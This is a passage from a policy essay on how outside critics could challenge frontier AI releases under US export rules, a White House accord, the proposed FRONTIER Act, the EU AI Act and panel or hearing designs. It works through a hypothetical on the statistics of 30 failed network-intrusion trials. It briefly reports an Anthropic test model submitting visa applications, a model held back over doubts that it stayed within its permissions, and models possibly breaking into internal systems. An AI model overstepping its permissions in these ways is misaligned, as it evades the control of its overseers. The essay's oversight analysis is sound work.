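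Constitutional claims have done better. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged controls that prevented him from publishing encryption software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that the controls violated his freedom of speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the court ruled again.

The department's regulations also let a person "directly and adversely" affected by an individual decision appeal internally, normally within 45 days. A developer would qualify, and a foreign customer who lost access might. Someone who wanted the restriction to stay would have great difficulty qualifying, because lifting it would take nothing from them personally.

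The department sometimes invites comments even when it does not have to. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most advanced closed models. The rule took effect immediately, but the department accepted comments until May 15. Two days before that deadline, under a new president, the department announced that it would rescind the rule, and nobody could have forced it to answer the comments first.

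Nearly all these openings protect people the government has restricted. A critic who thought Fable 5 was still dangerous on July 1 had no right to see the evidence for restoring it, file an objection, or appeal.

### The accord and its deadlines

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 leaves more to the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive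 order and industry accord*).

The accord originally had no dates, but the White House announced several in December, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. These controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

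The public has no formal part in writing these standards, which are the companies' own. The announced steps include no public draft or comment period. Each company also hires its own auditor, and the auditors have no set deadline. They may still produce useful findings, but the commitments do not promise that outsiders will see them.

Trump has called the accord "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Federal Trade Commission might also bring a deception claim against a company that publicly promised an audit and never arranged one, although a promise to set "minimum internal standards" is vague enough to be easy to keep.

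A task force of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. In October, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force told companies to report and immediately correct rogue behaviour by their models (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). One of its vice chairs is building a system for AI companies to report such problems to the government. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15.

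That meeting may have given critics a small opening. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The council is an advisory committee under federal law, so it generally has to announce its meetings, hold them in public and accept written statements. A critic could submit evidence about a particular model, but the council does not have to respond, and the smaller groups that draft its reports can meet in private. The task force has 120 days from the October meeting to settle how the government should handle AI, so critics have until about February 12, 2027.

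### What the FRONTIER Act would give critics

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would replace much of this improvised system. Its sponsors include Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The House referred it to two committees on July 23, 2026, and it had gone no further by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

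The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give critics the most influence while the government was writing the rules. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and would have to do so through notice and comment. Critics could ask for measurable risk thresholds, and the Under Secretary would have to answer any significant argument. Critics could also petition for stricter rules later, and those with standing could sue over the final text. This would be a real gain over California, which lets developers choose their own thresholds.

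The bill would require every large developer to have a yearly audit of whether it had followed its framework. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an auditor licensed by the Under Secretary. That auditor would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. Under SB 53, the developer makes this kind of judgement, which US courts usually leave to an agency.

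The licensed auditor would report at least every six months, following these steps:

1. The auditor sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the auditor in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the auditor gives an opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes the auditor's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

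This duty to respond has short deadlines, but the developer owes it to the auditor, not to the public. The bill would penalise a developer for failing to reply, but not directly for replying and declining to follow the advice. The Under Secretary's rules could, however, require corrective action in some circumstances.

The auditor's independence would depend heavily on the licensing rules. The developer would choose the auditor, as Anthropic chose its invited reviewers, and would presumably pay it. But unlike those reviewers, the auditor would have a legal right to unredacted material, and the developer could not block its report to the government. The Under Secretary, advised by expert panels, could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed auditor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

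Outsiders would have few rights in a dispute over a particular model. They could report a safety incident, but the Under Secretary would be required to review only the reports that come from developers. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge an excessive redaction, but a journalist or scientist could not. Audit material that reaches the government would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act.

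The bill also has no citizen-suit provision like the one in the Clean Water Act, which lets private people sue polluters. Only the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could enforce a developer's duties. The fines could be much larger than those under California's SB 53, because each day of a violation would count separately. A developer that took 30 days to supply a missing assessment could be fined up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

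A federal bill would take away powers that some critics now have under state law. According to a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would override state rules on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law. Laws that apply to businesses in general would survive, so California could probably continue its deception claim against OpenAI, but a suit that relied on SB 53 itself would be much harder to sustain.

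### Who could challenge an emergency order

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", including one that a company used only internally. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and could last 90 days, with renewals. The developer would have far more rights in this process than anyone else:

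| | Developer | Outside critic |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before an order | Yes, unless the danger is too urgent | No |
| Evidence | Everything the secretary relied on, if it asks for a hearing | Published final orders, with redactions |
| Hearing | A ruling within 30 days of asking | None |
| Request to lift the order | An answer within 14 days | None |
| Court | Arbitrary-and-capricious review of a final order | The same review, but only with standing |

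The secretary would have to prove the case for an order at the hearing. This sensibly protects against arbitrary bans, but the bill has no similar procedure for a critic who thinks the secretary should have acted. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts normally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. A critic's best route would probably be to persuade the licensed auditor, who must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours.

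The bill would also bar the government from using export controls as it did in June when the reason is an imminent catastrophic risk. Emergency orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model for that reason. Outsiders would benefit indirectly, because the secretary would have to publish each final order. Officials could still try to use export controls for another reason, such as keeping a technology from a rival country.

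### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Mowshowitz considers it a version of the FRONTIER Act, with some provisions tougher than the original and others more lenient (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, so the government would have less control over who could call themselves independent. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would be rewritten.

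The two proposals differ most in who must go to court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary issues an order, which the developer can then challenge. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work, objected that this seemed to set an enormously high bar.

A court case could help outsiders because judges usually put at least part of the evidence on the public record and often accept briefs from non-parties. But a critic still could not start the case, and the model could stay in use while the judge decided. The objection about the high bar is convincing, especially for a danger that experts dispute, because courts have little experience of deciding when such a risk is imminent. The collider case shows how easily a judge can dismiss an unfamiliar danger as speculative.

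The draft is not a bill before Congress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied publicly to Calvin and accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

### Complaints and alerts in the European Union

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a violation complain to a national market surveillance authority, the type of agency that polices unsafe products. The authority must take the complaint into account, but it has little power over frontier models because only the European Commission can enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. The authority can ask the Commission to use its powers, so a complaint about a model's safety may have to pass through two bodies before anyone investigates.

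Under Article 89, only "downstream providers", which build AI systems on top of a model, can complain directly to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The complaint must set out the facts, the provisions involved and why the complainant thinks the model's provider broke them. A firm that sells a medical assistant based on a frontier model would qualify. A nonprofit that offered a free chatbot based on the model might also qualify, because the Act covers free systems too. That would be an inexpensive way for a critic to gain the right to complain, though the AI Office could argue that the chatbot was a pretext.

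A company that builds on a model also depends on its provider for access and prices, so it may be reluctant to accuse the provider of breaking the law. Neither article guarantees a reasoned decision, whereas EU data protection law lets people go to court if an authority ignores their complaint for three months.

### The scientific panel's alerts

A panel of up to 60 independent experts has the strongest opening. Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's test for "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The alert must give facts and reasons. Panel members may not work for a model provider, but the Commission selects them, much as the FDA selects its advisers.

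Unlike an FDA committee, the panel can raise a concern that the AI Office has overlooked or would rather avoid. It can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider, although the Commission may refuse. Outsiders have no right to make the panel consider their evidence, but one well-supported report could persuade members who are already worried.

The Commission may investigate after an alert, but it does not have to. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

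Article 90 does not require anyone to publish an alert, so the lack of a published one would not prove that the panel had found nothing to worry about. A critic who sent evidence to the panel might also never learn whether the panel had used it.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The main change was to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems. The proposal left the panel's alerts unchanged, but it would make the AI Office the sole supervisor of many AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model. Complaints about a leading developer's chatbot would then move closer to the officials who supervise its model.

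A critic who disagreed with the Commission's response would struggle to challenge it in court. Under the EU treaties, people can usually challenge a decision addressed to somebody else only if it affects them directly and individually. In 1998 the EU's highest court used this test to reject a case brought by Greenpeace and residents of the Canary Islands over EU money for two power stations. The court reasoned that the project affected them in the same way as everyone else in the area. A critic who feared that a model might cause a catastrophe would face the same problem.

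Environmental groups can now also ask the Commission to review many of its own environmental decisions, and it must reply with reasons. The AI Act has no equivalent, although a critic can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration but cannot overturn a decision.

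## One objection to one model release, taken through each design

In this hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a frontier model in 30 days. It has tested whether the model can break into a simulated company network without human help, and the model failed all 30 trials. The developer claims that the model succeeds less than 2 percent of the time. Below that rate, its safety framework requires no extra safeguards. A critic objects that 30 failures are too few to show this, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to about 9.5 percent. It would take 149 failures in a row to bring that limit below 2 percent.

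The critic's arithmetic is correct, anyone can check it, and the developer can answer the objection by running more trials. If a procedure handles even this objection badly, the procedure is probably at fault.

### How 30 failures become 9.5 percent

Suppose the model succeeds in a share *p* of attempts and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run of failures would happen only 5 percent of the time:

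(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 30 trials, 0.05^(1/30) is about 0.905, so the bound is about 0.095, or 9.5 percent. When *p* is 0.02, *n* is ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98, or about 148.3, so the developer needs 149 failures to support its claim.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound | Chance of this run if the true rate is 5% | Chance of this run if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
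| 30 | 9.5% | 21% | 74% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5% | 55% |
| 149 | 2.0% | Under 0.1% | 22% |
| 299 | 1.0% | Under 0.1% | 5% |

The critic has shown that the developer's evidence is weak. This doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because the bound is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero.

The developer can also reasonably object to the number 149. A model with a true rate of 1 percent satisfies the claim, but it has only a 22 percent chance of failing all 149 trials. A fairer test would allow an occasional success. With one success, 236 trials would still put the upper bound just under 2 percent. The developer would have to fix the number of trials beforehand, or it could keep adding trials until the result looked good.

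The 95 percent level is a convention too. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula for medical trials that also works at other confidence levels. At 80 percent confidence, 80 failures in a row would be enough. The developer's 30 trials support its claim with only about 45 percent confidence (1 − 0.98^30), which few people would accept as proof.

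All these figures depend on the trials being independent, and in published results they often aren't. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results from several developers, one from each, in which a model had never or almost never succeeded. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's was a count of tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. A critic would learn little about other networks from 30 attempts at one. The paper also warns that when a developer does not give the number of trials, a reported "0%" may be rounded.

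Even a true rate below 2 percent may not be reassuring. If an attacker can try 50 times and each attempt has an independent 2 percent chance, the attacker has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Rarer dangers soon require an impractical number of trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer once in every 1,000 requests. Such a model would have a 73.1 percent chance of getting through StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 harmful requests, without giving a harmful answer. Cutting that chance below 5 percent would take about 3,000 requests, more than the largest set the paper reviewed. Developers can automate short requests, but they cannot easily run 3,000 trials that each need an expert.

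### Thirty days against an 11-week release cycle

The 30-day window comes from President Trump's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The window ends when the developer shares the model with selected "trusted partners", who may get it before the public does. The government's tests are classified and concern cyber abilities, and the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, lists the access period as one of two notable changes from a rejected May draft, so the 30 days are probably a compromise rather than an estimate of how long a good review takes.

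Only the government gets this early access. The hypothetical is more favorable to the critic because it assumes the developer publishes its claim and the number of trials on the first day.

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic released new models about every 11 weeks. It opened Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, released its 5.1 models in September, and dated its system card for Mythos 5.2 November 9. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that regulators approve new models before release, and expected only a few companies to do frontier training runs, each once or twice a year. That expectation may still hold for training, since several releases can come from one training run. But at this pace, a procedure required for every release would run nearly five times a year for Anthropic alone.

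The table sets the six designs against this pace, using durations from real cases.

| Design | When the critic can file | How long comparable cases took | Releases in that time, at one every 11 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment docket | When an agency proposes a rule | 14 months from petition to final rule on coal ash | 5 or 6 |
| Impact statement | When an agency starts its study or publishes a draft | 2.2 years, the median for 2024 | About 10 |
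| Advisory panel | Before the panel votes | 74 days, typically, from a positive vote to a drug's approval | About 1 |
| Party hearing | Early in the licence review | Six months to a year, under the nuclear regulator's new targets | 2 to 5 |
| Framework complaint | After the developer publishes its results | No deadline under California's SB 53 | No limit |
| Invited review | When the developer shares its report | 3 weeks for METR's exchange on Opus 4.6, 11 weeks for its first embedded study | 1 or fewer |

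Only the exchange on Opus 4.6 would have fitted into 30 days, and by then that model was already in public use.

Testing the objection itself takes much less time. The developer must run another 119 trials. If an expert takes an hour to grade each one, four experts could finish the grading in about 30 hours each. Most of the delay in the table comes from notices, drafting, scheduling and appeals, so a procedure designed for this kind of dispute could be far quicker.

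### A comment docket for test standards

The critic cannot use notice and comment against the release, because no agency has proposed a rule about it. They would have to wait for a proposed rule on testing and then ask for a general requirement. For example, they could ask the agency to require any developer that claims a success rate below some level to report the number of independent trials and the 95 percent upper bound on that rate.

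This comment needs only the formula and a few published system cards, not secret data. The agency would have to answer because the point is relevant and would change the rule if accepted. It would probably agree to at least part of the request, since agencies in Shapiro's study accepted clarifications more readily than stricter limits, and a duty to report the bound resembles a clarification. A minimum of 149 trials would be a stricter limit. Either way, the model in the hypothetical would have been on sale for a year or more.

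An FDA docket open in October 2026 shows who tends to take part. The agency was collecting feedback on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber drew partly on its July roundtable with more than fifty leaders, including FDA representatives. A critic could also send the FDA the argument about sample sizes, but the agency would have no duty to respond because a discussion paper is not a proposed rule.

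Regulators may also worry about setting fixed rules in a field that changes so fast. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier models. It separates problems on which experts disagree from those on which experts agree but organisations fail to act. The critic's objection seems to belong to the second group, because the formula does not depend on which model the developer is testing. Experts disagree much more about which tasks to test and what success rate is tolerable.

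A workable rule would therefore fix the method and leave the tasks to guidance that the agency can update quickly. Before testing, the developer would record the rate it wants to prove, the confidence level, the number of trials and what counts as a success. It would publish the result in the same terms.

The main danger is that developers would meet the requirement with easy, artificial trials. Thirty realistic attacks on a complicated network may reveal more than 149 attacks on a simplified one. The rule would have to require developers to justify their choice of tasks separately, and critics would still need another procedure to dispute that choice.

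### An impact statement when the government buys the model

A private company's release does not trigger the National Environmental Policy Act, so the critic would first need a federal decision to challenge. A federal agency's decision to buy the model could be one, if a new law opened such purchases to challenge. The AI Now Institute, a research group, has proposed an algorithmic impact assessment for systems that public agencies want to use. As the Social Science Research Council describes the proposal, the public could review the technology before the agency signs any agreement.

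In the hypothetical, an agency that wanted the model would publish a draft assessment and the critic would comment on it. The critic would need the number of trials, the conditions of the test and the alternatives the agency had considered. The agency would have to answer, but it could do so by adding a sentence acknowledging that 30 failures leave open a success rate of up to 9.5 percent, and then buy the model anyway. After *Seven County*, a court applying similar standards would probably accept that. The critic would have corrected the record but would not have obtained another trial of the model.

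Companies could also write such assessments themselves. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, warns that any such system depends on information only the companies have, so they would inevitably have some discretion over what to assess and how. Their wish to make money and avoid liability would shape the result. The hypothetical developer might describe the network test at length and mention the number of trials in an appendix, or run fewer tests to have less to disclose.

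Selbst still supports the assessments, both to make engineers think about harm early and to create a record for later policy. The first will be difficult in the short term, but the second is easier and does not require every company to comply fully. If developers reported trial counts in the same format across 20 system cards, a regulator could see which dangers they had barely tested, even if each company presented its results as favourably as possible.

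The length of the assessment matters because developers release models so often. Selbst contrasts proposals based on environmental statements, which could run to hundreds of pages, with the questionnaire of about 60 questions that the Canadian government uses for its own automated systems. A developer could write one full assessment for each family of models and a short supplement for each new version. The supplement should list the alternatives to an immediate release, including more trials and release only to vetted users. Publishing the supplement 30 days before the release would give the critic time to ask why the developer had rejected those alternatives.

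### A standing panel for single releases

An advisory panel suits this objection better, because drug reviewers already deal with the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, regulators expect the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of patients to approximate the 95 percent upper limit on the side effect's true rate. For the hypothetical's 30 trials, the rule gives 3/30, or 10 percent, close to the exact 9.5 percent. The rule also applies to subgroups, so if the 30 trials were split equally among three kinds of network, the exact limit for each kind would be about 26 percent.

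*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests that when a study reports no harm, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A panel could similarly ask the developer whether the testers gave the model good tools and enough time, or stopped each trial after ten minutes.

The critic could make the objection in a written submission or in a few minutes at the open hearing. They would need the test plan and the number of trials. The panel would put the question to the developer, and most members would probably vote that the data did not show a rate below 2 percent. The regulator would make the decision and could still allow the release on the grounds that other safeguards made up for the uncertainty.

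No US agency currently approves frontier models in this way, but the idea has prominent supporters. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, wants an approval process like the FDA's. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton said that persuading the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work and that AI should face at least that requirement. The site also reported that OpenAI had held back its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether the model obeyed users and stayed within its permissions. Companies can evidently delay a release because of their own test results, but Hinton's proposal would require them to persuade an outside body before releasing a model.

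In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments plus a government licence that depends on the results. They argue that a simple copy of the drug system would fit frontier AI badly because the regulated product is hard to define, nobody knows the probabilities of many possible harms, the risks can spread beyond a model's users, and many parties shape how a model works in practice. They expect better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to solve some of these problems.

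The hypothetical illustrates the first two. The product might be the model alone, or the model with a web browser, hacking tools and a filter that blocks suspicious requests. Thirty failures without tools are weak evidence of what the model can do with them. The formula also works only for a danger that somebody has thought to test for, so 149 failures to break into a network would not put an upper limit on the chance of an unforeseen harm.

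*Certified Safe* (2024) takes aircraft certification as its main model instead. The regulator would authorise a large training run in advance. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on a list of requirements for release and an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would verify the results. This order suits the critic's objection because a dispute over whether to run 30 or 149 trials would come up months before release, when the number is still easy to change. Opening the draft list to public comment would let outsiders raise the objection.

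A standing panel could then deal with what remained in the last 30 days:

1. On day 1, the developer publishes its claim, its test plan and the number of trials.
2. By day 8, anyone may file an objection of up to two pages.
3. On day 11, the panel questions the developer and the critic, then votes on whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. From day 12 to day 25, the developer runs the missing trials.
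5. By day 30, the regulator publishes its decision and answers the panel in writing.

If any of the new trials succeeded, the developer would have to make a weaker claim, add safeguards or postpone the release. Belfield's proposal would similarly let regulators demand more tests, more safeguards or further training if independent tests did not show that a model was acceptably safe.

The panel would have a heavy workload. Five developers releasing models at Anthropic's pace would produce about 24 releases a year, while the FDA held only seven advisory committee meetings in 2025. The panel would have to skip minor updates, using published criteria for what counts as minor.

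### A hearing on a disputed trial

In a hearing like those for nuclear reactors, the critic would file a contention early in the licence review. The objection should pass the strict test for admission, because it challenges a particular claim and includes a supporting calculation. Standing would be harder to settle, because an attacker could use the model against a network anywhere, so there is no equivalent of the 50-mile presumption for reactors. The law creating the hearing would have to say who could take part.

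The developer would answer first, probably by running another 119 trials. If the model failed them all, the judges would dismiss the contention as moot, as they did when the company behind the Long Mott reactors supplied missing information. The critic would have obtained better evidence without a hearing, so this objection doesn't require one.

The right to read trial transcripts and question the people who graded them would be more useful if the two sides disagreed about what happened in a trial. Suppose the model completed nine of the ten steps in an attack, and the testers recorded a failure because it needed a hint for the last one. If that trial should count as a success, the observed success rate is 1 in 30, or 3.3 percent, and the 95 percent upper bound rises from 9.5 percent to about 14.9 percent. The critic could discover this only by reading the transcripts and questioning the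 graders, which a commenter or a speaker at a panel's open hearing normally has no right to do.

An AI hearing could be limited to disputes of this kind and held mostly in writing. A neutral statistician and a security expert would read the disputed transcripts, ask the testers both sides' questions and rule within 14 days. If the developer added evidence during the case, the critic should get five days to respond before the experts dismissed anything as moot.

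### A complaint under the developer's framework

A critic could complain under the developer's own framework as soon as they had read the system card, provided the framework made a promise precise enough to compare with the test. If the framework promised to show "with 95 percent confidence" that the success rate was below 2 percent, 30 failed attempts would not be enough. If it promised only to treat the model cautiously unless success appeared "rare", the developer could say it had used its judgement.

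The developer would not have to answer, and under SB 53 only California's attorney general could seek a penalty. The critic might also argue that "less than 2 percent" was a misleading statement about risk. The developer would reply that it had made a reasonable estimate in good faith, which would be a plausible defence if it had also published the number of trials. It would most likely change the sentence to "the model failed all 30 trials" and leave the release unchanged. That would still be an improvement, because readers could then calculate the bound themselves.

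Developers could fix much of this voluntarily. A framework could require every claim about a rate to include the number of trials and the upper bound on that rate. It could also let anyone file a complaint, promise a reasoned reply within ten days and keep a public log of complaints and replies. The company would still be judging its own work, but journalists, customers and the attorney general could see an unanswered complaint about 30 trials.

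### A question passed on by an invited reviewer

An invited reviewer could raise the objection before the release if the developer shared its draft early enough. The reviewer could see the transcripts, check whether the trials were independent and ask whether anybody had left out an unsuccessful batch, and the developer's staff would answer. Anthropic has corrected its reports after similar questions from METR, which suggests that the developer would change its text. The developer would be much less certain to run more trials or delay the release, because the reviewer could not require either.

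The critic in the hypothetical has not been invited to review the model and could only hope that the reviewer thought of the same problem or read the critic's post. The agreement between developer and reviewer could have the reviewer collect questions from the public for a week, choose the most important, and later publish the list, marking which ones the developer had answered. The developer could redact details of an attack but not the number of trials. The reviewer should also be free to publish before the release date, since a good question about sample size is much less useful once the model is in use.

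### Evidence too dangerous or valuable to publish

In the hypothetical, the developer could publish the number of trials, the time allowed, the scoring rule and the number of successes without helping anyone break into a network. Publishing the tasks and transcripts might help an attacker, because they could contain working attacks. A developer that withholds the whole test for that reason is hiding more than it needs to.

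*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests how to divide such information. Government bodies would receive everything, including how developers train their models. Independent experts and other participating developers would receive safety test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards. In our hypothetical case, vetted experts could therefore see the test results before release.

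The division is less clear in practice, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge, because a method of making a model safer may also reveal how to make it more capable. In the hypothetical, an expert might want to know whether the developer had trained the model on similar networks, which affects how much the trials prove. Because this is a detail about training, the developer might disclose it only to the government. An expert who cannot see it should be able to ask the government to check it and publish a yes-or-no answer.

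### Models already in use, updated or impossible to recall

The 30-day window is tied to the model's release, but the risk may begin earlier, because the developer's own staff may have used the model for months by then. A model that can break into networks could do so from inside the company. *Certified Safe* lists unapproved internal use among the main obstacles to any approval system and recommends regulating models from early in their development. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). With such a disclosure, a critic would at least know when to object. The panel could start its 30 days when a developer first plans to give a model broad access to the company's internal systems, rather than at public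 launch.

Updates cause a different problem, because a test result applies only to the version tested. Suppose the developer answers the critic by running another 119 trials, but has trained the model further since the first 30. The developer cannot simply combine the two sets, because they may describe models with different abilities. The 119 failures alone give an upper bound of about 2.5 percent, which is too high to support the claim. An approval should therefore name the version, tools and safeguards it covers. A change to any of these could trigger a short repeat of the most relevant tests, and a larger jump in ability would require the full number of trials.

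Some developers also publish a model's weights, which anyone can then copy. *Certified Safe* recounts how US inspectors in 1937 recovered the remaining 234 gallons of a poisonous medicine that had killed more than 100 people. Nobody could recover every copy of a model's published weights. If the developer in the hypothetical kept the weights private, it could release the model on time, finish the trials within two weeks and withdraw access if the results were bad. If it planned to publish the weights, the critic's objection would be a good reason to wait. A sensible rule would require all the trials before anyone published weights, but let the developer offer the model through its own servers in the meantime.

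### Independent reviewers and objections from rivals

Every design with expert reviewers draws on a small group of people, many of whom have worked for a developer or hope to. Kolt and colleagues want independent experts to have specialist knowledge, skill at finding weaknesses and very good information security. They list impartiality as a requirement for government bodies but not explicitly for the experts. Selbst doubts that private assessors would solve the problem of companies judging themselves, because the assessors would probably depend on the industry for money and need a reputation for being friendly to it.

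People from outside the AI industry could assess much of the critic's objection. Checking whether 30 trials are enough takes a statistician, who could come from medicine or aviation and have no connection to the company. Judging whether the simulated network was realistic takes a security expert, but not necessarily one who builds AI models. A panel could therefore fill most of its seats from other fields and keep one or two for people who know frontier models well, who would disclose their ties to developers. All developers could pay into a common fund, and the regulator could assign reviewers from a pool, so that no company chose or paid its own reviewers.

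Competitors have expertise that many outsiders lack, and a strong reason to misuse it. New releases come about every 11 weeks, so delaying a rival's model by 30 days would take away over a third of the time before its next one. A competitor could file repeated objections, or pay an apparently independent group to file them. But barring competitors would exclude some of the people best able to notice a bad test, and the objection that 30 trials are too few is valid regardless of who raises it.

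Limiting delay would work better than limiting who may object. Objectors would have to disclose who had paid for their work and file everything by the same deadline, and they could delay a release only for as long as the missing trials took to run. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers receive safety information only if they contribute their own. The same principle could apply to objections, so that a company demanding 149 trials from a rival would have to publish how many it had run on its own latest model.
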